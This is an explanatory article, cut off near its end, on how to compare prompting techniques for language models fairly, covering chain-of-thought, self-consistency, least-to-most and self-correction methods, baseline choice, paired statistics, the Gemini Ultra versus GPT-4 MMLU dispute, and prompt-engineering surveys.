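# Comparing prompting techniques for language models like for like: what surveys and controlled tests show

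## Prompting techniques and the parts of a fair comparison

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user supplies a prompt, and the model produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The wording of the prompt can change whether the reply is correct, and since 2022 researchers have published many methods for writing prompts that get more correct answers from the same model. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) calls such a method a prompting technique and lists 58 for text alone. A technique leaves the model unchanged and may specify a single prompt or a sequence of prompts, with rules for what goes into the next one.

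A paper that introduces a prompting technique usually reports higher accuracy with it than without it. These results cannot be used to rank techniques, because each paper uses its own models, questions, wording and baseline. To learn which techniques help, and where, readers need a basic understanding of how each one works, and then experiments that test them under the same conditions.

### One problem, many prompts

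Here is a small word problem. A shop has 5 boxes of 12 pencils. It sells 26 pencils, and then 2 more boxes arrive. How many pencils does it have now? The 5 boxes hold 60 pencils, 34 remain after the sale, and the delivery adds 24, so the answer is 58. Someone who adds 2 pencils instead of 2 boxes gets 36.

Every technique sends this problem to the model in one or more calls, each consisting of one prompt and one reply. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the researcher's code has to copy any earlier reply that a later call needs into the new prompt. Each technique, even those named after human activities, such as "reflection" and "debate", is a rule about which text goes into which prompt.

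The simplest technique is to get a direct answer, a reply with no written working. The researcher can ask for only the number, or write the start of the reply, "The answer is", and let the model finish it. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question, so the model might see a problem about 3 bags of 4 apples, with the answer 12, before the one about pencils. Zero-shot prompting gives no examples. A persona is a sentence such as "You are a patient mathematics teacher" placed before the question.

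Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by adding the working to the few-shot examples, eight of them for most of their arithmetic tests. The apple example now includes its working (3 × 4 = 12, so the answer is 12), and the reply about pencils tends to follow the same pattern, going through 60, 34 and 24 before reaching 58. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. Their version takes two calls. The first produces the working, and the second repeats the question and the working and ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model completes it with a number. One call is enough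 if the prompt also tells the model to finish with its answer in a set format, as Mirzaei (2026) does in *Sample More, Reflect Less*.

Self-consistency relies on a model's ability to give different replies to the same prompt. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding, or temperature 0, always takes the most probable one. At a higher temperature the program draws a token at random, favoring likelier ones, so the same prompt can lead to different chains of thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 chains for each question and returned the most common final answer. If five chains on the pencil problem end in 58, 58, 36, 58 and 34, the technique returns 58. The hope is that sound chains reach the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. The vote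 works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and option letters and hard for essays.

Decomposition has the model split the problem into smaller questions. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) introduced one version, least-to-most prompting, in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One call produces the list of sub-questions, such as how many pencils the shop started with and how many were left after the sale. The original question goes at the end of the list. Each question then gets its own call, with the earlier questions and answers copied into the prompt. For grade-school word problems, Zhou and colleagues merged the procedure into a single prompt, whose solved example first lists the sub-questions and then works through them.

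Plan-and-solve needs no examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, replaced "Let's think step by step" with a longer instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out step by step. A fuller version adds instructions to pick out the relevant quantities and calculate intermediate results. As in Kojima and colleagues' method, a second call to the model extracts the number. The boundaries between families of techniques are loose. Wang, Xu and colleagues present plan-and-solve as a kind of zero-shot chain-of-thought, while Schulhoff and colleagues classify it as decomposition, along with tree of thoughts, in which the model proposes several possible next steps, rates them and continues from the promising ones.

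In self-correction, the model criticises, rewrites or chooses among its own answers. Suppose its first reply to the pencil problem is 36. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the next prompt contains the problem and the reply, with a request for specific feedback. The feedback may point out that 2 boxes arrived, not 2 pencils. It may also miss the error, or object to a reply of 58, which is correct. Another prompt then contains everything so far, with a request for an improved solution. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments, or until the feedback indicates that the solution needs no more work.

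In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model makes an attempt and an evaluator scores it. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for a fresh attempt. The evaluator can be a program, a rule of thumb or a language model, and the choice matters a good deal. When Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on questions about Wikipedia articles, they used a program that checked whether each attempt matched the correct answer and gave the model the result. In Mirzaei's version, the model judges its own attempt without access to the correct answer. Mirzaei also runs a "forced" variant, which skips the judging and always reflects and retries three times.

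Best of N is the simplest kind of self-correction. The model produces N separate solutions to the pencil problem, then is shown them all in one more prompt and asked which is most likely correct. Self-consistency starts from the same samples and differs only at the last step, where it takes the most common answer instead of asking the model to choose. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an older method with a similar name that goes beyond prompting, because it trains a separate model to score the candidates.

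Multi-agent debate runs several copies of a model, called agents, on the same question. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), each agent first answers alone, so three agents might give 58, 36 and 58. Each agent then receives the others' solutions and is asked to update its response, and this step can be repeated. Mirzaei takes a majority vote over the final answers.

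Each technique's procedure determines its number of calls. Below, N is the number of samples, R the number of rounds and A the number of agents. The examples for the last five techniques use Mirzaei's settings.

| Technique | Calls per question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, few-shot, persona | 1 | 1 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 1 | 1 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought, plan-and-solve | 1, plus 1 if a separate call extracts the answer | 1 or 2 |
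| Least-to-most | 1 + number of sub-questions, or 1 if merged | 4 for the pencil problem |
| Self-consistency | N | 1 to 16 |
| Best of N | N + 1 | 9 with N = 8 |
| Self-Refine | 1 + 2R | 7 with R = 3 |
| Reflexion | 2 to 1 + 3R | 2 to 10 with R = 3 |
| Multi-agent debate | A × (1 + R) | 9 with A = 3, R = 2 |

Published counts of model calls do not always agree. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. Their illustrations label the opening answers "round 1", which would make six calls, but Mirzaei counts nine. For Reflexion, Mirzaei's table lists a minimum of one call, apparently leaving out the call in which the model judges its first attempt.

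### Reasoning models

These techniques date from 2022 and 2023, when models often answered hard questions immediately unless the prompt led them to work through the steps first. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, whatever the prompt says. Developers typically train them to do this by having them attempt many problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the reasoning that leads to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, and as of late 2026 all the leading models are reasoning models.

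Such a model complicates any comparison of prompts. It may answer the pencil problem with only "58" after generating hundreds of tokens of working that the user never sees, so the reply only looks like a direct answer. A user who adds "Let's think step by step" is then requesting something the model was going to do anyway. Many of these models also have a setting for how much effort to spend, and two runs at different settings are hardly runs of the same system.

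### What has to stay the same

The usual measure of a technique is its gain:

gain = accuracy with the technique − accuracy with the baseline

A technique's gain depends on the baseline, which is whatever condition the researcher compares it against. The gain is the difference between the two scores in percentage points. If a model gets 62 of 100 questions right with chain-of-thought and 50 with direct answers, the gain is 12 points. The relative improvement is 24 percent, which makes the same result look larger. Against a few-shot baseline that gets 58 right, the gain from chain-of-thought is 4 points.

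To credit the gain to the technique, a researcher has to rule out every other possible cause by holding the following fixed.

1. The model, down to its version. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and the plan-and-solve experiments used its successor, text-davinci-003. Both papers include zero-shot chain-of-thought, but a comparison of the accuracies across the two would measure the change of model too.
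2. The questions. Calls cost money, so researchers often test on a random sample. One sample can easily be harder than another.
3. The wording of everything that is not part of the technique, including standing instructions and the requested answer format. If only one of two prompts warns the model to watch its units, the warning may be doing the work. Mirzaei gives almost every method the same standing instruction, which already includes reasoning step by step, so the starting point there is a chain of thought and not a direct answer.
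4. The decoding settings, chiefly the temperature and the cap on reply length. Perfect equality is out of reach here, since self-consistency needs a temperature above 0 and researchers usually run single-answer techniques at 0. Mirzaei checks how much this matters by comparing one greedy chain of thought with one sampled chain. A tight cap is its own hazard, because it can cut off a long working before the answer appears.
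5. The answer extraction, meaning the rule that finds the final answer in the reply. Kojima and colleagues took the first number after their answer prompt, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. Other researchers take the last number. On a reply that ends "58 pencils, or nearly 5 full boxes", a last-number rule returns 5 and marks a correct solution wrong.
6. The token budget. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls where a chain of thought takes one, and extra computation can raise accuracy whatever the model spends it on. Mirzaei counts every token a method generates, including critiques and notes that never reach the final answer.
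7. The information available. A Reflexion run that learns after each attempt whether it was right has something that a single chain of thought lacks. Retrying only the wrong answers would raise the score even if the written reflections were useless.

### Pairing the questions

Even with all this in place, luck can still affect the result. Suppose a technique gets 77 of 100 questions right and its baseline gets 70. Whether the 7 points mean much depends on how many of the same questions both get right, which can't be worked out from the two averages. The table shows two invented cases.

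| Outcome on a question | Overlapping successes | Unrelated successes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 69 | 54 |
| Only the technique right | 8 | 23 |
| Only the baseline right | 1 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 22 | 7 |
| Technique total | 77 | 77 |
| Baseline total | 70 | 70 |

Questions that both conditions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gain. If the successes overlap, only 9 questions are left, and they split 8 to 1 in favour of the technique. Nine tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided, in either direction, about once in 25 tries. If the successes are unrelated, 39 questions are left, and they split 23 to 16. A fair coin tossed 39 times would give a split at least that lopsided about one time in three.

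The standard error makes the same point in percentage points. It is the typical amount by which the gain would shift if the researcher drew another 100 questions of the same kind. If t is the number of questions that only the technique gets right, u the number that only the baseline gets right and n the total, then

standard error = (100 / n) × √( t + u − (t − u)² / n )

This comes to 2.9 points for overlapping successes and 6.2 for unrelated ones. A researcher who knows only the two averages, or who ran the two conditions on separate samples of questions, has to assume the successes are unrelated and use 6.2, which makes a gain of 7 look unremarkable. A question that is hard under one prompt tends to be hard under another, so the overlapping case is more realistic and pairing usually helps. Pairing requires a record of every answer, so a reader with only a published table of averages cannot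 do it.

Mirzaei estimates the same uncertainty by resampling. A program draws 150 questions at random from the 150 test questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the paired difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form a confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the sampled replies, which would take repeated runs to measure. Because one technique out of seven can easily look good by chance, Mirzaei also applies the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are several comparisons.

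### Test sets that recur

Much of the evidence comes from a few public collections of questions.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take 2 to 8 steps, of which 1,319 are for testing.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, many with a formula for an answer.
- MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams.
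- GPQA has four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard for outsiders even with a search engine.
- BIG-Bench Hard collects 23 tasks, many of them logic or language puzzles, on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater.

Blind guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right on MMLU and GPQA, which are multiple choice. Mirzaei avoids this format because a method can score points without a correct derivation.

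## Papers that introduce a technique and the baselines they choose

The first evidence about a prompting technique usually comes from the paper that introduces it, and the technique's inventors choose the baseline for that paper. Four such papers appeared between January and May 2022, and much of what researchers have tested since comes from them.

### Four papers from 2022

Wei and colleagues tested few-shot chain-of-thought on five families of models. The largest model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic word problems, commonsense questions and small symbolic puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several words. The baseline prompt used the same solved examples without the working, so the two prompts differed only in the working. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. Models below roughly 100 billion parameters did not benefit.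 They tended to write fluent but illogical steps, and often scored worse than with direct answers. The gain was very small or negative on problems that take only one step.

Kojima and colleagues compared zero-shot chain-of-thought with a zero-shot direct answer on 12 sets of questions, mostly using text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Zero-shot chain-of-thought raised accuracy from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. They also tested few-shot chain-of-thought with Wei and colleagues' eight examples, and it scored 48.7 percent on GSM8K and 93.0 percent on MultiArith. The new technique was therefore far better than asking for the answer directly but clearly worse than few-shot chain-of-thought, published four months earlier, though it had the advantage of needing no examples.

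In the self-consistency paper, Wang and colleagues used a higher baseline, a single greedy chain of thought prompted with those same eight examples. They drew 40 chains per question and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, PaLM improved from 56.5 to 74.4 percent and code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, from 60.1 to 78.0, a gain of 17.9 points each. The smallest model they tried, with 20 billion parameters, gained 3.2 points.

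Zhou and colleagues also used chain-of-thought as the baseline for least-to-most prompting, and ran everything on GPT-3 models. Their best-known result is on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a list of actions. On this test, code-davinci-002 got 99.7 percent right with least-to-most and 16.2 percent with chain-of-thought. On GSM8K, with one solved example for each technique, the scores were 62.39 percent with least-to-most and 60.87 percent with chain-of-thought.

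| Technique | Baseline | Model and test | Baseline score | Technique score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | Few-shot direct answer | PaLM, GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Zero-shot direct answer | text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 |
| Self-consistency, 40 chains | One greedy chain of thought | PaLM, GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | +17.9 |
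| Least-to-most, one example | Chain-of-thought, one example | code-davinci-002, GSM8K | 60.87 | 62.39 | +1.5 |
| Least-to-most | Chain-of-thought | code-davinci-002, SCAN | 16.2 | 99.7 | +83.5 |

The gains in the last column are measured from different baselines, so they don't rank the techniques. Self-consistency is compared with few-shot chain-of-thought, so its 17.9 points come on top of chain-of-thought's 39. The GSM8K gains of self-consistency and least-to-most would have been much larger if measured against a direct answer.

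### Ways a baseline can be weak

The most common weakness is probably that nobody tuned the baseline. Researchers can spend weeks improving their own prompt, then copy the rival one from an old paper or write it in an afternoon. Zhou and colleagues report an unusually clear case of how much this can matter. For GSM8K they also wrote longer prompts, each with several solved examples. One of the four examples in the chain-of-thought prompt stopped a step early, giving the $17 a customer spent instead of the $3 change she received. With that prompt, chain-of-thought scored 62.77 percent and least-to-most scored 68.01. After they corrected the example, chain-of-thought scored 68.61, so least-to-most went from 5.2 points ahead to 0.6 behind. Zhou and colleagues found the error themselves and explained it in a footnote to an appendix, but the main results table in the final version still has the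 old 62.77.

A baseline's score can also depend on a single wording. Kojima and colleagues compared direct answers with chain-of-thought using two different phrases to draw out the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answers were right 12.7 percent of the time with their usual phrase and chain-of-thought 54.8 percent, a gain of 42 points. With the plainer "The answer is", direct answers got 54.3 percent and chain-of-thought 52.3, a loss of 2 points. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7 percent score can't reflect much about reasoning. Presumably many of the replies contained neither a yes nor a no. Kojima and colleagues printed both sets of figures, but a reader who saw only the first would greatly overestimate the benefit of chain-of-thought on these questions. Other researchers have since audited how published studies obtain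 direct answers.

Self-consistency generated 40 reasoning chains where its baseline generated one, so the headline gain does not separate the benefit of voting from the benefit of extra computation. Later comparisons that equalize computation address this problem directly. For chain-of-thought, Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone could explain the gain. In one control, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation that solves the problem. This did no better than answering directly, which suggests that the content of the steps matters. However, an equation is much shorter than a written-out solution, so the control covered only part of the extra length.

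The new technique's prompt may also contain more information than the baseline's. On SCAN, the least-to-most and chain-of-thought prompts shared 14 examples of how to turn commands into actions, but least-to-most had 8 more that showed how to break a long command into short ones. Including them seems fair because they are part of the technique, but the 83.5-point gap then reflects both splitting the command and showing the model how to split it.

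A baseline can be well run and still be the wrong comparison. Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Direct answers scored 85.8 percent, chain-of-thought 81.0 and self-consistency 88.4. Self-consistency therefore gained 7.4 points over chain-of-thought but 2.6 over direct answers, and the 2.6 is the relevant figure for a user deciding whether its 40 chains are worth running.

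Researchers also tend to pick tasks that suit their technique. Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most for problems harder than the examples in the prompt, and tested it on such problems. When the model had to join the last letters of 4 words, least-to-most beat chain-of-thought by 94.0 to 89.4 percent; with 12 words, it won by 74.0 to 33.6. The pattern is similar but weaker on GSM8K, where the one-example version of least-to-most led by 6 points on problems that need five or more steps and trailed by 2 on two-step problems. Choosing harder problems was a sensible way to test their idea, and they were open about it. But most people's questions look more like GSM8K than SCAN, so most people can expect a gain closer to the 1.5 points on GSM8K than to the 83.5 on SCAN.

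The choice of model can similarly affect the result. With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 99.7 percent of SCAN, text-davinci-002 solved 76.0 percent (on a sample of 100 commands), and the older code-davinci-001 solved 60.7 percent. All three models belong to the GPT-3 family, so a paper that tests only one family, or one model in it, doesn't show how much of the result is due to the technique.

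Disappointing results also tend to go unpublished. Suppose 20 groups each test a technique that has no effect on 100 questions, with a standard error of 2.9 points (the figure for overlapping successes in the earlier example). The best of the 20 results will show a gain of about 5 points on average. If only that group writes a paper, it can report a gain for a useless technique even though every number in the paper is accurate.

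### Habit, cherry-picking and a count from another field

Some of this could be deliberate. A researcher who tries six tasks, finds a gain on two and reports only those two is cherry-picking. But most weak baselines probably come from uneven debugging rather than dishonesty. Researchers look for bugs when their new method loses and stop looking when it wins, so they fix errors that hurt the new method more often than errors that hurt the baseline. Zhou and colleagues' faulty example fits this description, and ill will is a poor explanation for it because Jason Wei, the first author of the chain-of-thought paper, is also an author of the least-to-most paper.

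In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) measured how common weak baselines are in a different field, where researchers train neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods can. They considered a comparison fair if it was made at equal accuracy or equal running time and against an efficient standard method. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79 percent) failed at least one of these two conditions. The papers that met both tended to report smaller improvements.

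McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the results against stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven times. One network had been reported as 24 times faster than its original baseline but was 10 times slower than the stronger one. They chose mostly well-known papers on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not a rate for the whole field.

McGreivy and Hakim also found that researchers tend to report speed when it makes their method look good. Some papers use a type of network known in the field to be slower than standard methods. In a random sample of 60 of those papers, only 5 mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods. McGreivy and Hakim attribute this partly to incentives, since positive results are easier to publish, but also to good intentions. Researchers who hope that machine learning will be useful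 for science are less interested in writing about the cases where it isn't.

The 79 percent figure should not be applied to prompting. One cause that McGreivy and Hakim identify is that machine-learning researchers often know little about numerical methods, and choosing and building a good solver takes expertise. A prompting researcher, by contrast, can run the rival technique by pasting in different text. The two rules transfer better. Equal running time becomes an equal token budget, and an efficient standard method becomes a baseline that someone has tried to make work well. Self-consistency's headline comparison would fail the first rule.

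### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

The choice of prompt can also decide which of two models looks better. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023. In *Gemini* (2023), Google's Gemini Team reported that the model scored 90.04 percent on MMLU, against 87.29 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. The team presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat human experts, whose score MMLU's creators had put at 89.8 percent.

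The 90.04 came from a method the team called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. The model writes 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agree, the program uses the majority answer. Otherwise, it uses a single greedy answer that the model gives without written reasoning. The team set the required level of agreement using a separate set of validation questions. They also published the results of simpler methods, some in an appendix.

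| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| One greedy answer, no chain of thought | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Majority vote over 32 chains of thought | 85.0 | 87.3 | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 chains | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

GPT-4 leads in every row but the last. Google tested GPT-4 with uncertainty routing too, but it gained nothing over the ordinary vote, while Gemini Ultra scored 5 points higher. The two methods differ only on questions where the chains disagree, so on those questions Gemini Ultra's quick answer must have been right much more often than its majority answer. That is odd, and it evidently wasn't true of GPT-4. Giving both models the same prompt, the usual idea of fairness, was not enough here because someone still had to choose the prompt.

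Microsoft, which sells access to GPT-4, replied on 12 December with a blog post, *Steering at the Frontier* (2023). Its researchers had developed a technique called Medprompt for medical exam questions. It finds solved examples similar to the question, has the model write out its reasoning, and chooses the final answer by a vote over several calls. GPT-4 scored 89.1 percent on MMLU with 5 calls per question and 89.56 percent with 20. The researchers then created Medprompt+ by adding a set of simpler prompts and a rule for deciding between the simple and the elaborate answers, based partly on the model's confidence. It scored 90.10 percent. They noted that Google had used a related method. According to Microsoft, the whole exercise took a couple of days.

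GPT-4 was ahead again, by 0.06 points, or eight or nine of MMLU's approximately 14,000 test questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.36 points, six times the lead. Prompting alone had raised GPT-4's score by 3.7 points, from 86.4 to 90.10, more than the gap between the two models in any row of the table. A reasonable conclusion is that GPT-4 was somewhat better with simple prompts, and that the two were level when each company used the best prompt it could find.

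Comparisons on the other tests in the dispute were also inconsistent. On GSM8K, the Gemini Team reported 94.4 percent for Gemini Ultra and 92.0 for GPT-4, and wrote that the prompting technique was the same. But their results table lists a majority vote over 32 samples for Gemini Ultra and five-example chain-of-thought for GPT-4. Microsoft got 95.27 from GPT-4 with no examples. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Google's run of GPT-4 scored 52.9 percent, just under Gemini Ultra's 53.2, while Microsoft's run scored 68.42. A 15-point difference between two runs of nominally the same model is hard to attribute to the prompt alone. The companies may have used different versions of GPT-4 or scored the answers differently, but the published tables don't show whether they did.

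About a year after Medprompt was introduced, Microsoft researchers found in *From Medprompt to o1* that the reasoning model o1-preview with no prompting technique largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt made o1-preview perform worse.

### What a proposal paper has to show

It would be unfair to blame the people who propose techniques for this, because their task is to show that an effect exists. Before 2022, it was not obvious that a model could solve many more word problems if the prompt contained a few worked solutions, and one good demonstration was enough to establish it. Ranking all known methods is a different project that takes far more resources, and it makes little sense until the methods exist.

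A better example erased least-to-most's 5-point lead, but better wording is very unlikely to have closed the 39-point gap between chain-of-thought and direct answers on PaLM. Wei and colleagues also checked that their result didn't depend on one particular prompt. Three of them wrote out the working independently, one wrote a second, terser version, and they tried three random sets of examples from the GSM8K training questions. With LaMDA, a Google model of 137 billion parameters, every version beat direct answers by a wide margin.

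Beyond their headline comparison, Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency against sample-and-rank, which draws the same number of replies and keeps the one the model gives the highest probability. Sample-and-rank helped, but much less than self-consistency. They also tested self-consistency against beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and returns the most probable. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, a small model scored 16.1 percent using beam search with ten beams and 25.3 percent using self-consistency with ten sampled chains.

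Wang and colleagues' most informative test used an ensemble. They shuffled the solved examples into 40 different orders, took one greedy answer from LaMDA for each order and chose the final answer by vote. On GSM8K this scored 19.2 percent, compared with 17.1 for a single chain and 27.7 for self-consistency. The ensemble and self-consistency both use 40 replies, so the 8.5-point difference comes from sampling varied chains from one prompt rather than from the number of replies. This is much better evidence for the technique than the 17.9-point gain in the abstract, even though the gain is smaller and the model weaker. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged the extra computation and advised users to start with 5 or 10 chains, because most of the gain comes early.

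## Literature surveys and meta-analyses

Because one paper's gains cannot be ranked against another's, researchers review many papers together, in either a survey or a meta-analysis. A survey describes techniques and sorts them into groups. A meta-analysis averages measurements of the same effect from many studies, so that one study's odd baseline or lucky sample counts for less. Of the two, only a meta-analysis can estimate how much a technique helps. Authors do not always distinguish between the two terms.

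### Finding and sorting the papers

For *The Prompt Report*, Schulhoff and colleagues followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews in which reviewers record each step from the first search to the final list of papers. They searched three online collections of research papers for 44 keywords and found 4,247 different records. People then read a sample of 1,661 papers and marked whether each belonged in the review, mainly by checking whether it proposed a new technique that uses ordinary text prompts and does not train the model. Two people judged 300 of these papers independently and agreed on 92 percent.

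GPT-4 screened the rest. The team checked its decisions against human ones on 100 papers. Of the papers GPT-4 accepted, 89 percent belonged (its precision), and it accepted 75 percent of the papers that belonged (its recall). Human and GPT-4 screening together selected 1,565 papers. Missing a quarter of the relevant papers matters less in a catalogue of techniques than in a review of drug trials, because an important technique usually appears in more than one paper, while the missing trials might contain the unfavourable results.

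The team used these papers to list 58 text techniques in six categories. Few-shot techniques concern the choice and order of solved examples. The zero-shot category includes personas and instructions to reread the question. Chain-of-thought belongs to "thought generation", least-to-most to decomposition, self-consistency to "ensembling" (combining several replies) and Self-Refine to "self-criticism".

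Schulhoff and colleagues call this work a meta-analysis, but they counted citations rather than pooling performance gains. Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought were among the techniques that other papers in the collection cited most, which shows that they are popular but is little evidence of how well they work. The team writes that "we make no claims to the validity of the presented techniques".

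A catalogue of techniques can mislead if it repeats each paper's headline number. *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (Sahoo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes 29 techniques, grouped by application, and gives results for most of them. Tree of thoughts solved 74 percent of Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 4 percent for chain-of-thought. Chain-of-symbol, which replaces descriptions of a spatial layout with short symbols, raised ChatGPT's score from 31.8 to 92.6 percent on a task about stacked bricks. Logical chain-of-thought, which has the model check each step, added 0.16 points on GSM8K with one model and 1.42 with another. These results come from different models and tasks, and Sahoo and colleagues ran no common test that would allow a ranking.

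Surveys can also omit details of the results they quote. Sahoo and colleagues repeat the 17.9-point gain of self-consistency on GSM8K without mentioning that it used 40 reasoning chains. They also give an accuracy of 90.2 percent for chain-of-thought with PaLM without naming the test. Their summary table lists GSM8K as the technique's dataset, but Wei and colleagues reported 56.9 percent on GSM8K.

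### Six techniques on MMLU

Schulhoff and colleagues ran a small test of their own, comparing six techniques on the same model, GPT-3.5, and the same 2,800 MMLU questions. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject except human sexuality, which they dropped because the model refused to answer. The techniques were zero-shot and few-shot prompts, each with and without chain-of-thought, plus self-consistency combined with each of the two chain-of-thought versions.

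Unlike most papers that propose a technique, the study tested every technique except self-consistency in six versions, so its results show how far each technique's score depends on wording. For most techniques, the versions combined three phrasings of the basic instruction with two layouts of the question. For zero-shot chain-of-thought, the team varied the phrase used to prompt reasoning and included both "Let's think step by step" and the plan-and-solve instruction. For self-consistency, the team used only the best version of each chain-of-thought prompt and took three samples per question.

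Few-shot chain-of-thought performed best. Zero-shot chain-of-thought did much worse than a plain prompt that only asked the question, and even its best version did worse than every version of the plain prompt. Self-consistency improved zero-shot chain-of-thought but not few-shot chain-of-thought.

The team calls the drop unexplained. Chance is probably not the cause, because with 2,800 questions the standard error of a difference is at most about 1.3 points. The scoring rule may have contributed. A reply counted as correct if it fitted a recognisable pattern, such as having only one capital letter in parentheses or containing a phrase like "The correct answer is". A plain reply of "(C)" fits the first pattern, but a chain of thought that weighs up (A) and (C) before settling on (C) does not, so it would have to match another. If such replies often failed to match any pattern, the test partly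 measured how the model formatted its answers.

The self-consistency result is also weak evidence because the test used only three chains. Wang and colleagues advised using more, and a vote among three can correct one chain's wrong answer only if the other two both give the right one.

### A prompt engineer and an optimiser

In the second experiment by Schulhoff and colleagues, one person wrote one prompt to detect entrapment, the feeling that an unbearable situation has no way out. Clinicians regard entrapment as a major warning sign of suicidal crisis. Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts from an online support forum. Sander Schulhoff, an experienced prompt engineer and the survey's first author, worked with 121 of them, and the team kept the other 100 for a final test.

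The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A prompt with a short description of entrapment and a yes-or-no question scored an F1 of 0.40. The model found every post with entrapment but wrongly flagged three others for each correct one. Adding ten labelled examples raised the score to 0.45. The best prompt scored 0.53 and used ten examples with reasoning that the model had written after seeing the correct labels. Twenty such examples scored lower than ten, and a vote over three orderings of the examples scored 0.36.

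Some changes that should have made no difference also affected the score. Schulhoff had included an email explaining the project and accidentally pasted it in twice. Removing the duplicate from the best prompt lowered F1 from 0.53 to 0.45, and so did changing the names in the email. Even with an identical prompt, the score could vary by 0.04 between runs. With about 110 posts and dozens of attempts, some of the gain from 0.40 to 0.53 probably comes from picking the best of many noisy scores.

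The team then gave the task to DSPy, a program that searches for good prompts automatically. Over 16 rounds, it tried different sets of labelled examples and model-written demonstrations to find the highest F1 on the development posts. Its best prompt had an F1 of 0.548 on the 100 test posts, with a precision of 0.385 and a recall of 0.952. These figures imply that it found 20 of the 21 posts with entrapment and raised 32 false alarms. The team reported that it did much better than the human's prompts on the same posts. Schulhoff later said that the person had spent 20 hours and the program 10 minutes, and reported an F1 of nearly 0.6 after slight edits by hand.

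This is a useful demonstration but a poor comparison. The human's 0.53 comes from the development posts, while the program's 0.548 comes from the test posts. The model versions also differed. Schulhoff had moved to an older version of GPT-4 because the newer one kept giving mental health advice instead of a label, while the optimiser ran on a newer version. With only 21 positive posts, finding one more or one fewer would shift recall by almost 5 points.

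A test on a similar labelling task suggests that optimisers do not always help. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), automatic prompt engineering and chain-of-thought both lowered F1 slightly on average. Both started from a prompt that the researchers had already selected by systematic testing, which probably left less room for improvement.

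In the case study, Schulhoff tried to reduce false alarms by telling the model to flag only posts whose writers explicitly say they feel trapped. That instruction was part of his highest-scoring prompt, but it was wrong. Clinical experts who read the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly, and missing someone at risk is usually worse than a false alarm.

### Pooling 1,218 comparisons

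The main source for estimating a technique's effect is *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They examined which kinds of task chain-of-thought prompting handles better than asking for a direct answer.

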